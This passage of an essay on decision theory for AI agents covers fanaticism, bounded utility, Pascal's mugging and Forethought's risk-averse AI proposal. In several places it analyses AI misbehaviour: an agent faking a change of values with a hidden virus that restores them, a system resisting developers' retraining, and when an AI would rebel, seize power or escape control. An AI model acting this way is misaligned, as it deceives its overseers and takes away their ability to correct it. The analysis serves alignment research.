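The maximizer would rather make a narrower change, though. If the neighbour trusted it to keep a commitment never to attack, it could make that commitment and still take every other long shot. A ceiling would be better only if it were easier to verify or harder to evade, which is possible because the commitment would require someone to define an attack. Miller and colleagues see a similar difficulty with blackmail. An AI might give itself a strong aversion to paying blackmailers, but it would have to distinguish them from a negotiator who reasonably asks for $50 out of $100, or from a barista who won't hand over a latte for less than $3.95.

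They also suggest that an AI might change its utility function to become immune to Pascal's mugging. In their example, someone claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips throughout it, and the AI gives in even if it thinks there is only a one in a trillion chance that the threat is real. A ceiling on utility would solve this without requiring a definition of blackmail. A paperclip count can't fall below zero, so a ceiling would limit how much utility any threat could take away. But the linear agent would adopt the ceiling only if discouraging threats were worth more to it than all the long shots it would give up.

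Other agents don't always push an AI towards moderation. An AI splitting $100 with another agent would probably get $80 if it found anything less unbearable, but if the other agent were the same, both would get nothing. A paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies might visibly give itself a horror of green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, and these are as good as any others by its original standard.

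The agent would do better still if it could pretend to change. It might hide a virus in its code that restored the old utility function once the danger had passed. Others would look for such tricks, and so would the agent's new self, which would no longer want its old goals back. These precautions use up resources, and the remaining doubt makes others less willing to reward the change.

How much of its goal the agent gives up depends on how much competition it faces. Miller and colleagues expect an AI far more powerful than everyone else to keep its goal, an AI with a few strong rivals to change it somewhat, and an AI struggling to survive among many equals to abandon almost everything it originally wanted. A superintelligence that had already taken over the world would be closest to the first case, unless it worried about distant agents or simulators. Even then, it might only need to change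 its behaviour. Bostrom considers an agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will do. It might adopt altruistic goals to gain evidence that the others had too, but it could get the same result by acting as if it had those goals.

### Nothing definite to preserve

All these calculations assume that the agent expects a finite number of paperclips. With Solomonoff's prior, keeping its goals and rewriting them both have infinite expected value, so the agent can't rank them. The neighbour gives it no reason to change either, since dividing an infinite expectation by ten leaves it infinite.

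The agent may also have no utility function to preserve. A utility function exists only if the agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and even then it only summarizes those preferences. Critics of Yudkowsky's slogan have therefore replied that an agent should protect its preferences rather than its utility function. But even a paperclip maximizer's linear utility function doesn't settle whether a St. Petersburg ticket is better than the same ticket minus a dollar, so the agent may have no preference between the two to protect.

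People's preferences are inconsistent in more ordinary ways. In Omohundro's example, someone prefers Oakland to San Francisco, San Jose to Oakland, and San Francisco to San Jose, so they keep paying for taxis from one city to the next. The usual advice is to settle on a consistent ranking. In 2014 the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong described an alternative he called an unlosing agent. It starts with whatever incomplete and circular preferences it has, plus a rule against losing pointlessly. It might ride from San Francisco to Oakland and on to San Jose, notice that the next ride would complete a circle, and stay in San Jose.

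Each time the agent breaks a circle in its preferences, it settles on a preference that it must then keep. The more choices it faces, the more it resembles an expected-utility maximizer, and Armstrong suggests that an expected-utility maximizer is just an unlosing agent that has already faced every possible choice. But an agent that knows two outcomes are impossible doesn't need to decide which it prefers.

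An unlosing agent can listen to the genie and still keep ticket A, because it would recognize the swap as a pointless loss. It can also refuse Pascal's muggers if it expects to meet only a few thousand of them. Armstrong thought it should pay if it expected something like 3↑↑↑↑3 independent muggings, because the average result of that many bets would be close to the expected one. Critics objected that nobody could afford so many payments. They also doubted that the muggings would be independent, since an agent that overestimates one mugger's honesty will probably overestimate the next one's too.

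The rule doesn't prevent every loss. Suppose someone drops the traveller in one of the three cities at random and offers two rides at a dollar each. From San Francisco the traveller goes to Oakland and then San Jose, from Oakland to San Jose and then San Francisco, and from San Jose to San Francisco and then Oakland. The traveller never completes a circle, but still ends up in a random city, two dollars poorer. Armstrong answered that a forward-looking agent could break the circle at the start, and would turn down this outcome if it were offered openly.

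A linear paperclip maximizer wouldn't turn itself into an unlosing agent that refused Pascal's muggers, since it would count every refusal as a loss. But an agent with messy preferences doesn't need to become a fanatic to avoid exploitation. If its choices so far fit a linear utility function, they also fit a bounded one that is linear up to the largest prize it has considered and then levels off. Until it faces larger stakes, there may be no fact about whether it is a fanatic.

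### Paradoxes as evidence about values

Christiano thought Yudkowsky's slogan was too easy an answer. Someone with circular preferences could defend them the same way, and Christiano was confident that this person would be mistaken. He argued that even if a utility function isn't up for grabs, a person's intuitions about it are, and a contradiction among those intuitions is evidence that some of them are wrong.

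This makes sense for agents that are unsure what they value. Bostrom suggests that people often let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are, so an apparent change of values may be a change of belief about them. After reading about Pascal's mugging, one person decided that his utility function was probably bounded after all, and reported that this changed how he lived "not at all". The same conclusion might greatly change how a superintelligence acts, because it could pursue long shots that people can't.

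An AI won't treat paradoxes as evidence unless its goal gives it a reason to. Everitt and colleagues warn that if an AI's utility function changes as it learns about values, a realistic agent will want to stop learning, because its later self would pursue something else. To avoid this, designers could give the AI a fixed goal, such as acting on whatever values it would accept after careful reflection. Learning would then help it achieve its goal, so it would have a reason to investigate paradoxes.

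Doubt alone might not make the AI less fanatical, however. Suppose the paradoxes persuade it that its real utility function is almost certainly x / (x + 1000), but it keeps a 1 percent credence that the real one is x. If it weights the two functions by these credences and adds them up, it gets

0.99 × x / (x + 1000) + 0.01 × x.

The combined function still rises without limit. At 10¹² paperclips, the linear part contributes ten billion and the bounded part contributes less than one. The AI would pay the stranger nearly as readily as before, unless it rejected the linear function completely because of the paradoxes or combined the possibilities in some other way, such as by acting only on the most likely one.

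### What training might produce

The paperclip maximizer in the calculation has a utility function that someone wrote down, whereas a trained system gets its preferences from developers adjusting its parameters until its behaviour scores well. Those preferences may be inconsistent. In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-5.6 was risk neutral only when the stakes were small. A system like this is probably closer to Armstrong's unlosing agent than to a linear maximizer.

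It might not stay that way as it became more capable. Some researchers describe a trained mind as a collection of "shards", values that become active in particular contexts. In *ricraz's shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo complains that advocates of this view are so determined to rebut the picture of a rational expected-utility maximizer that they ignore how rational agents emerge from shards. He gives the example of ordinary human concerns, such as caring about other people's welfare, combining into a strongly utilitarian outlook. A system that simplified its values in this way might well arrive at a linear total, the simplest way to extend "more is better" to amounts it never encountered in training. It might also recognize what the linear total implies and decide that it had simplified too much.

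It is also unclear whether such a system would judge rewrites as a realistic agent does. Everitt and colleagues worried that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, could produce hedonistic agents. They also note that an agent could fully understand self-modification and still choose as an ignorant agent would. A superintelligence's knowledge therefore wouldn't guarantee that it protected its goals, though an agent that failed to protect them might not keep any goal for long.

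During training, the developers are in much the same position as the neighbour in the galaxy. They can observe some of the system's preferences and change it or shut it down if it worries them, so a system that foresaw this might adopt a ceiling or pretend to have one. The developers don't need the system's consent while they control training. If they wait until it has settled on a linear utility function and can resist them, a realistic agent will treat their proposed ceiling as a loss of paperclips and try to stop them.

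## Chains of small trades and events in ancient Egypt: the defences of fanaticism

A paperclip maximizer that rejects a ceiling because it would result in fewer paperclips doesn't need to ask whether fanaticism is reasonable. But an AI that was still settling its values, or that aimed to act on whatever values it would accept after careful reflection, would want to know what the alternatives to fanaticism were like. Several philosophers argue that the alternatives are at least as bad, and most of these arguments don't assume that an agent should maximize expected value.

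### The devil's trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one for ten years that works with probability 0.999. Then he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by a tenth of a percent.

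| Swaps | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 6 | 1 million | 99.4% |
| 693 | 1 followed by 693 zeros | just under 50% |
| 4,603 | 1 followed by 4,603 zeros | about 1% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

The person makes all 50,000 swaps and dies that night. Yudkowsky had posed a similar puzzle in a 2009 post, *The Lifespan Dilemma*.

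Every swap looks hard to refuse, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. An agent with linear utility makes all the swaps, because each one multiplies its expected years by 9.99. An agent with logarithmic utility stops after about a thousand swaps, though it would continue if the devil raised the number of years faster, for example by squaring it each time. An agent that values x years at x / (x + 1000) stops after six swaps. A million years already gives it more than 99.9 percent of its maximum utility, so it won't lower its chance by another 0.1 percent even for a googolplex of years.

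Beckstead and Thomas show that any way of ranking such prospects must have at least one of three unattractive properties:

- Recklessness: a large enough finite prize can make up for any odds, which is essentially fanaticism.
- Timidity: for some prize and some chance of getting it, no larger prize makes up for a slightly smaller chance, however strictly one defines "slightly".
- Non-transitivity: the ranking breaks the transitivity axiom.

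The proof follows the devil's method. If a ranking isn't timid, the devil can always find a better ticket with a slightly lower chance of working, and finitely many such steps can bring that chance down to any positive level. If the ranking is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the ranking is reckless.

This holds for any goal whose prizes can keep growing. But an AI that only wants to prove one theorem loses nothing by refusing the devil, because he can offer nothing better than a proof. An agent that gave up transitivity would risk accepting a series of trades that each looked like an improvement but together left it worse off, so a superintelligence would probably choose between recklessness and timidity.

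Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to challenge the idea that timidity is harmless because even a slightly smaller chance of something wonderful is a real loss. The raffle has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose someone redesigns the rescue equipment so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives, but with a 1 percent chance of a fault that reduces the number to 999. The next redesign saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if there is a fault, with the same 1 percent chance of a fault. After 1,000 redesigns, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and saves nobody if there is a fault.

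An agent that thinks the original raffle is at least as good as a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number of lives must hold that at least one redesign was not an improvement. Yet each redesign multiplied the main prize by ten and at worst lost one life in an event with a probability of one in a thousand.

Wilkinson's first argument for fanaticism, which he credits to Beckstead, also uses a chain of trades. Its main premise, which he calls Minimal Trade-Offs, is that a large enough prize can always make up for some fixed proportional cut in the chance of winning it, perhaps one part in a million. Wilkinson admits that a critic might reject this premise and accept that doing so rules out some good trades. His other arguments try to show that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than losing those trades.

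Reckless agents also face problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless agent runs into conflicts between dominance principles like those in the St. Petersburg lottery, whether or not it maximizes expected utility. It will also prefer any chance of an infinite prize, however small, to any finite prize for sure, because it already prefers the same chance of some larger finite prize to the sure one, and an infinite prize is even better.

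In Wilkinson's example, Dyson's Wager, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly prevent one death or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson concludes that the research is better, even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. A paperclip maximizer that reasoned this way would keep looking for a way to make infinitely many paperclips until it was certain that there wasn't one.

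### Multiplying every prize

Wilkinson's second argument uses a principle he calls Scale Independence. If one option is at least as good as another, multiplying every prize in both by the same number should not change that.

An agent that values x paperclips at x / (x + 1000) violates this principle. It prefers a 1 percent chance of 1,000 paperclips to one paperclip for sure, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.005 and the sure paperclip's is 0.001. But if both prizes are 100 times as large, it prefers the sure 100 paperclips (0.091) to a 1 percent chance of 100,000 (0.0099).

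If an agent rejects fanaticism but keeps Scale Independence, then at some low enough probability, no prize is better than even the smallest sure good. Wilkinson shows that there must then be two probabilities, arbitrarily close together, such that no prize at the lower one, however large, is better than any prize at the higher one, however small. For example, an agent that treats probabilities below one in a million as zero prefers a one-in-a-million chance of a single paperclip to a googolplex of paperclips at a probability one trillionth lower.

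Wilkinson finds this sensitivity absurd, and also impractical, because real agents can't estimate probabilities with unlimited precision. A critic could reply that fanatics are just as sensitive to the difference between zero and a tiny probability. Wilkinson answers that going from impossible to possible is a difference in kind, unlike the difference in degree between two tiny probabilities.

The weak point of this argument, at least for an agent with arbitrary goals, is Scale Independence. Wilkinson agrees that a person can reasonably value the hundredth dollar or apple less than the first, because dollars and apples are only means to other things. But he thinks a unit of moral value must always be worth the same. A paperclip maximizer wants paperclips for their own sake, but that doesn't require it to treat risk the same way at every scale.

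Wilkinson's other reason for the principle is that totalism allows comparisons of differences in value but has no natural zero or unit. An agent that treated large prizes differently from small ones would therefore be relying on something its theory of value doesn't contain. But paperclips have a natural zero and unit, so this reason doesn't apply to a paperclip maximizer.

### Paperclips in ancient Egypt

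Philosophers first used the Egyptology objection against averageism, the view that an outcome is better the higher the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. How happy the ancient Egyptians were affects whether a new life would raise or lower this average, so would-be parents might need to study Egyptology to judge whether having a child would be good.

Wilkinson argues that opponents of fanaticism face a similar objection even if they judge outcomes by adding up the value of every life. He relies on Background Independence, the principle that adding the same amount of value to every outcome of two options doesn't change which option is better.

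Suppose the agent with utility x / (x + 1000) can have either 100 paperclips for sure or a 15 percent chance of 1,000. If there are no other paperclips, it prefers the sure 100 (0.091 against 0.075). If 10,000 paperclips lie buried in Egypt, it prefers the gamble (0.9102 against 0.9099), although neither option affects the buried ones. The agent might therefore have to dig to find out how many are buried before it could decide.

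A different ceiling would avoid this. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) considers an agent that cares only about the number of happy lives and values n of them at −2⁻ⁿ. Its utility always lies between −1 and 0, so it isn't a fanatic. Each extra life in the background halves the utility of every outcome, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

If bad lives count as negative numbers, the formula gives the agent's utility no lower limit, so the agent would accept a large sure loss to avoid a tiny risk of a bad enough outcome. But a paperclip count can't fall below zero, so an agent that cared only about paperclips could have an upper limit like Russell's and still ignore events in ancient Egypt.

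It couldn't ignore every distant event, though. In a related argument by Beckstead and Thomas, the agent is uncertain about the distant events, and the same unknown facts also affect its own prospects. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that some metal is common throughout the universe. If it is, machines in a distant galaxy have already made a million paperclips, and a large local project would make a billion more. A small local project would succeed only if the metal was rare but occurred nearby, which has a probability of 1 percent.

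| | Metal common (50%) | Rare but nearby (1%) | Rare and not nearby (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the distant galaxy | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Added by the large project | 1 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Added by the small project | 0 | 1 million | 0 |

With either of these ceilings, the agent gains almost nothing from paperclips beyond the first million. The small project gives a 51 percent chance that the universe contains at least a million paperclips, while the large project gives a 50 percent chance. The agent therefore prefers a 1 percent chance of making a million paperclips to a 50 percent chance of making a billion.

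Beckstead and Thomas show that, as long as distant goods count as much as nearby ones, every timid agent will sometimes make a choice like this. It will do so even in some cases where the large project is a trillion times more likely to succeed and would produce a trillion times as much.

These arguments apply only to goals that add up goods in different places. An AI that wants one particular power station to run for a century has no reason to care what happened in ancient Egypt. Neither does an AI that counts only the paperclips it makes itself, although if the total value it assigns to them has a ceiling, its choices would still depend on how many it had already made.

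People find it strange that events in ancient Egypt could affect what they should do today. This objection applies to an agent whose goal counts every paperclip in the universe, but the agent might not see a problem. If it wanted the universe to contain plenty of paperclips, it might think it sensible to check how many there already were.

### Digging in the Indus Valley

Wilkinson raises a different objection to an agent that rejects fanaticism but accepts Background Independence. The objection is based on Tarsney's earlier result that uncertainty about the total value of the world can make a long shot stochastically dominate a sure good.

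Suppose an agent can either save one life for sure or take a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving an enormous number, and it doesn't think the gamble is better. Suppose it is also very uncertain how much value the past contained. If that uncertainty is spread widely enough, the gamble dominates, so the agent has to prefer it.

Wilkinson's example is the Indus Valley civilization, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE and is less well known than ancient Egypt. Suppose that all of the agent's uncertainty is about how well life went there, and that years of excavation would reveal the exact answer. Once the agent knew the answer, the past would only add a fixed amount to every outcome. Background Independence implies that the long shot would then be no better than the sure life, whatever the excavation had found. The agent can predict this conclusion, but it must still prefer the long shot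 until it has done the digging. Wilkinson calls this the Indology objection and considers the result even more absurd than the one about Egypt.

This objection doesn't apply to an agent with utility x / (x + 1000), because that agent rejects Background Independence. What it learned about ancient Egypt could change how it ranks its options, so it would have a reason to excavate.

The objection also fails against a paperclip counter with Russell's ceiling, although that agent accepts Background Independence. The argument works only if the background could be arbitrarily bad, and a paperclip count has a minimum. A sure 100 paperclips guarantees a total at least 100 above the smallest possible background count. The long shot doesn't guarantee this, so it can't dominate. Wilkinson's Indology objection is therefore a problem for an AI that weighs happiness against suffering, but it gives a paperclip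 maximizer no reason to stay a fanatic.

### The same principles against fanaticism

Russell calls the principle behind the Indology objection Negative Reflection. Under this principle, if A would be no better than B given every possible answer to some question, then A is no better than B before the agent learns the answer. Principles like this are plausible for agents with any goal, because a judgement based on more information should be at least as good a guide as one based on less.

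Fanatics violate Negative Reflection too. If one of two independent St. Petersburg tickets has slightly better prizes, it stochastically dominates the other. Yet whatever prize that ticket turned out to have won, the agent would then prefer the other ticket. The genie exploited this same weakness. Russell proves that stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection together imply that fanaticism is false. Wilkinson's argument for fanaticism uses both, so its premises can't all be true.

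Russell finds a similar problem with Separability, the general principle that distant events never affect the ranking of local options, even when the agent is uncertain about those events. This principle would support Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies. Let W be a St. Petersburg lottery with happy lives as prizes. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities, but each of their prizes is one life smaller, so W is better than either. By Separability, having W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than having X here and Y there.

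Now suppose an extra coin toss decides which of X and Y creates only one life. The table shows the cases in which W creates 2, 4 or 8 lives.

| | Heads, W = 2 | Heads, W = 4 | Heads, W = 8 | Tails, W = 2 | Tails, W = 4 | Tails, W = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W in both places | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

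X and Y still have the right probabilities. For example, X creates one life with probability 1/2, three with probability 1/4 and seven with probability 1/8. But X and Y together always create exactly as many lives as W creates in both places, so neither arrangement can be better than the other.

Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest violations of Separability might be acceptable, but they object to the dramatic ones that timidity requires. Russell shows that a version of Separability restricted to lotteries with finitely many outcomes is consistent with stochastic dominance and still leads to fanaticism. But this restriction seems hard to justify. If distant events are irrelevant because the agent can't affect them, they should be irrelevant however many outcomes a lottery has.

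With this restriction, the principle also never applies to the choices of an agent with Solomonoff's prior, because all of the agent's options have infinitely many possible outcomes.

Another option is to keep full Separability and cap the value of each region separately. A paperclip maximizer of this kind would never let a distant galaxy affect its local choices, but moving paperclips from one galaxy to another could make the universe better or worse. Russell doesn't settle on any of these views and concludes that every consistent one is very strange.

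### Two islands and a volcano

Kowalczyk defends fanaticism with an argument about rescues. A volcano threatens two islands, one with a single inhabitant and one with four. The captain of the only boat can try to reach just one of them. The boat is certain to reach the island with one inhabitant but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the island with four.

Suppose the captain doesn't know who is on which island, and each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Heading there gives each person a 1/5 chance of survival. Heading for the large island gives each person a 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 chance, which is better for everyone. Learning who is on which island shouldn't change the captain's choice, because it doesn't matter which people survive. By the same reasoning, the captain should head for the large island whenever the expected number of survivors is higher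 there, however small the chance of reaching it.

Each person in the story only compares two chances of surviving, so nobody has to give up a sure good for a small chance of a larger one. Even someone who ignored tiny probabilities in their own life could accept that a higher chance of surviving is better.

However, Kowalczyk's premises contradict one another when infinitely many people are in danger. He describes two ways of helping that save the same numbers of people with the same probabilities, although one gives every person a better chance. He compares this to Galileo's puzzle about whether there are fewer square numbers than whole numbers. The squares are only some of the whole numbers, yet each whole number has its own square. Kowalczyk suggests that "better", like "fewer", has no single correct meaning in infinite cases, and that fanaticism about rescues is true on every reasonable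 meaning. He concludes only that one rescue is better, not that the captain is obliged to choose it.

A paperclip maximizer could ignore this argument, because it doesn't care about improving any particular paperclip's chance of existing. An AI that cared about each person for their own sake would have to take the argument seriously. Developers who gave such an AI a ceiling would make it reject some rescues that gave everyone a better chance.

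### When caution goes in a circle

Many people reject fanaticism simply because it seems absurd. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, presents fanaticism's verdicts as an apparent counterexample to expected value theory. Wilkinson distrusts such intuitions because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. The journal *Ethics* published Wilkinson's paper and later Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024).

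A superintelligence presumably wouldn't confuse 1 in 100 with 1 in 1,000,000, but it could still care very little about small chances. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) shows a limit to how consistently it could do so. Tarsney points out that long shots rarely involve a choice between certainty and a tiny probability. A voter's candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning already, and one more vote raises it very slightly. Someone who dislikes fanaticism should therefore also dislike giving up a sure benefit for a tiny increase in an ordinary probability.

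Suppose an agent always prefers a guaranteed extra paperclip to shifting 25 percentage points of probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better. A real agent's threshold would be far lower, but 25 percent keeps the table short. There are four equally likely states of the world.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Option 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
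| Option 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Option 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Option 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each option after option 0 adds one paperclip to the previous option in every state and then takes away five in one state. The agent always prefers the extra paperclip, so it prefers each option to the one before. But option 4 gives four paperclips for sure and option 0 gives five for sure, so the agent also prefers option 0 to option 4, and its preferences form a cycle.

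The argument works for any threshold, though the circle gets longer as the threshold falls. If an agent ignores only differences smaller than 10⁻¹⁵, the circle has at least 10¹⁵ steps, so the agent would be difficult to exploit. Even so, an agent without circular preferences can't always prefer a sure improvement to a tiny shift in probability if it always prefers more paperclips for sure to fewer and there is always a better outcome. An agent with bounded utility can also rank every pair of options consistently, so it will sometimes prefer the tiny shift.

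Tarsney doesn't conclude that fanaticism is correct. To get even a weak form of it from this argument, he has to assume that rational preferences are transitive and rank every pair of options, and he doubts the second assumption. He thinks people who find fanaticism counterintuitive should allow preferences that leave some pairs unranked. Such preferences are neither fanatical nor consistently opposed to fanaticism.

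An agent with such gaps might begin with only one preference among the options in the table, for option 0 over option 4. It could then trade its way from option 0 to option 3, treating each choice as a binding preference. When someone offered it option 4, it would refuse, because accepting would contradict its earlier choices. Tarsney says this behaviour might be unreasonable but isn't obviously irrational.

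This is much like Armstrong's unlosing agent, and it suits a trained AI with incomplete preferences better than it suits a paperclip maximizer. A linear maximizer can rank all five options, and it never leaves option 0 for option 1, because that would lower its expected number of paperclips from 5 to 4.75. An AI with gaps in its preferences could turn down long shots for a very long time before its past choices forced it to accept one.

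## A successor that prefers $394 to a half-chance of the universe

Unlike an agent with gaps in its preferences, an agent with a ceiling on its utility can turn down long shots for good and still rank every pair of options consistently. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes such an agent in detail. Its utility for a wealth of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where wealth includes the present value of its future pay. Its utility is 0 when it has nothing, 0.63 at $100 and 0.98 at $394, and never reaches 1. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent treats a given gamble the same way however rich it is.

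Suppose the agent can either cooperate with its developers, who have promised it x dollars, or rebel and try to seize everything. It thinks there is a 51 percent chance that the developers will pay and a 50 percent chance that a rebellion would succeed. If either fails, it gets nothing. However much it could seize, rebelling has an expected utility of at most 0.50, so cooperating is better if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50.

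This requires e^(−0.01x) to be less than 1/51, so x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393.18. An offer of $394 is therefore enough, even if the prize for rebelling is the whole universe. If the agent discounts future pay at 10 percent a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth the same as that offer.

The agent cares much more about the odds than about the size of the prize. If it were 90 percent sure that the developers would pay, an offer of $82 would be enough. If it thought a successful rebellion was more likely than payment, no offer would be enough. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wrote the paper with William MacAskill, calculated in an online discussion of Forethought's proposal that an agent with a secure salary worth $800 would rebel only if its chance of success exceeded 99.97 percent. A superintelligence might well be that confident, so capping its utility would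 not by itself make it safe.

Making the agent even more cautious could make it behave worse. If the 0.01 in the formula were 1, the agent would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than accept a 51 percent chance of $394.

The agent believes the stranger's promise with credence 10⁻²⁰, so it would pay at most 10⁻¹⁸ dollars for any prize the stranger offers. But Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that a bounded agent still pays a mugger something, and pays too much if the bound is very high. If the 0.01 were 10⁻³⁰, the agent would pay up to ten billion dollars for a large enough prize, even though its utility would still be bounded.

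### A thousand coin flips

Forethought concedes that it looks unwise to prefer $394 to the universe at nearly the same odds, but finds little that would lead a reflective AI to abandon such preferences. Such an AI maximizes expected utility, so it satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and avoids the usual money pumps. If its probabilities are coherent, it also avoids the usual Dutch books.

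Another worry is that the successor might gamble more once it realized how many choices it would face. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility and $50 in the bank can have either $40 for sure or a coin flip for $100. It takes the $40. But if it faces a thousand of these choices at once, each with an independent flip, it prefers to gamble every time. The flips pay $50,000 on average, and the chance that they pay less than the safe $40,000 is below one in a billion. Many copies of the agent, each facing one flip, might reason the same way and all agree to gamble.

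Neither argument works against Forethought's agent. It values one flip at about $38, so it takes the $40. For independent gambles, the expected value of e^(−0.01w) for the total is the product of the expected values for each gamble. A thousand flips are therefore worth about $38,000 to the agent, and it still prefers the safe $40,000. If it would reject each of several independent gambles, it would also reject all of them together.

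The agent is consistent because its utility at these sums is so close to the ceiling that only terrible luck makes a noticeable difference. The outcomes that count most in its calculation are those in which the thousand flips pay only about $27,000, and the chance of doing that badly is less than 1 in 10⁴⁸. So an agent that ignores tiny chances of enormous gains bases its choice on a far smaller chance of a disappointing total. This isn't a mistake by its own standards, so it has no reason to change. But someone who disliked fanaticism because it gives tiny probabilities so much influence might not consider this agent an improvement.

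### A ceiling without a floor

The formula's treatment of losses is more troubling. If w can be negative, utility falls exponentially with no minimum. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* uses the same function without the constant 1, and some of its training descriptions give losing $500 a utility of about −148. On that scale, having nothing has a utility of −1, and no gain can raise utility above 0. So the agent would turn down a coin flip that might cost it $70, no matter how much it could win.

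Forethought gives a more extreme example, in which an AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. It applies the same formula to the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. Now suppose it can have an enormous number of blue paperclips, but with a one-in-100-million chance of getting 2,000 red ones instead. The expected utility is at most

1 − 10⁻⁸ × e²⁰ ≈ −3.9,

which is worse than having no paperclips at all.

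A mugger can therefore do much better with threats than with promises. Suppose the mugger threatens to impose a loss, the agent's credence in the threat is 10⁻²⁰, and paying would remove the danger completely. The table shows the most each agent would pay, assuming both can go into debt.

| Threatened loss | Linear agent | Forethought's agent |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10⁻¹⁷ dollars | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ dollars |
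| $5,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ dollars | $397 |
| $10,000 | 10⁻¹⁶ dollars | $5,395 |
| $1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁴ dollars | $995,395 |

The linear agent, the fanatic here, would dismiss all four threats, but the agent with the ceiling would pay nearly the whole million to avoid a one-in-10²⁰ chance of losing it.

The agent's expected utility can also diverge again. Suppose the agent must toss a coin until it lands heads and pay $70 for each toss. It will lose only $140 on average. But each further toss halves the probability and slightly more than doubles the disutility, so the expected utility is minus infinity, and the agent would rather lose a trillion dollars for certain.

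The genie who sold St. Petersburg tickets could exploit this. If the agent owed the cost of one such series of tosses, the genie could reveal the cost of another and offer to swap the debts for a $100 fee. The agent would accept no matter what the second cost was, although it would have refused the same swap before hearing the result. Its immunity to money pumps therefore doesn't extend to lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, and neither does its agreement with the axioms. Kosonen shows that if the axioms cover such lotteries, continuity requires utility to be bounded above and below.

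Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, raised the problem of threats in the discussion of Forethought's paper. In one of his examples, an adversary threatens to launch red paperclips into space and destroy the Earth, so that nobody can make blue ones, unless the AI helps it take over the world. Thornley replied that the AI would probably refuse because the message could be a test by its developers, who can watch it more closely than an adversary can and can stop paying it if it betrays them. Dai answered that the adversary needs very little credibility, as long as it is less likely to carry out the threat if the AI gives in. Thornley then suggested that developers could reward the AI for reporting threats, or make smaller threats of their own.

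These measures might well work for an AI under close supervision, but a superintelligence that had escaped human control would have nobody to report the threat to.

The missing floor could also make the agent dangerous when nobody threatens it. Forethought warns that a risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a slight chance of something worse. It argues that paying the AI reduces the temptation to rebel for such reasons, because the AI can use its pay to soften a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of 2,000 red paperclips, and only a successful rebellion would prevent it. Rebelling cuts the chance to 10 percent. Cooperating leaves it at 20 percent, but in about half of those cases the AI has made 394 blue paperclips. The chance of getting the red paperclips without the blue ones is then 9.8 percent, and the AI narrowly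 prefers to cooperate.

### Losing the floor to save the dig

A floor would fix all this, but it would cost the agent one of its most attractive features. Suppose Y paperclips lie buried in Egypt, and an option would add X more. If X and Y are independent, the expected utility of the total is

1 − E[e^(−0.01X)] × E[e^(−0.01Y)],

where E stands for the expected value. The second factor is the same for every option, so as long as it is finite, the agent can rank its options without digging. This answers the Egyptology objection, at least when the agent's own prospects don't depend on the same unknown facts as the distant paperclips. Russell's agent, which values n happy lives at −2⁻ⁿ, has the same kind of utility function with a steeper curve.

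Forethought points out that only constant absolute risk aversion and risk neutrality make an agent's choices independent of background risk. It likes this independence partly because the AI won't become bolder as it gets richer, and partly because developers can judge the AI's choices without knowing how much it thinks it owns. An agent whose utility is bounded above and below cannot have this independence if gains and losses can be arbitrarily large.

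For example, suppose the agent used the same formula for positive totals but gave every negative total a utility of 0. If Egypt contained 1,000 more red paperclips than blue ones, a sure 100 blue paperclips would leave its utility at 0, so it would prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of 10,000. Without that surplus of red paperclips, it would take the sure 100. A smoother floor would make the change less abrupt, but the agent would still have a reason to dig in Egypt to find out how many paperclips of each color were there.

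This choice arises for agents that weigh good things against bad ones without limit. An agent that only counts paperclips, or whose wealth can't fall below zero, doesn't face it, because its utility already has a floor.

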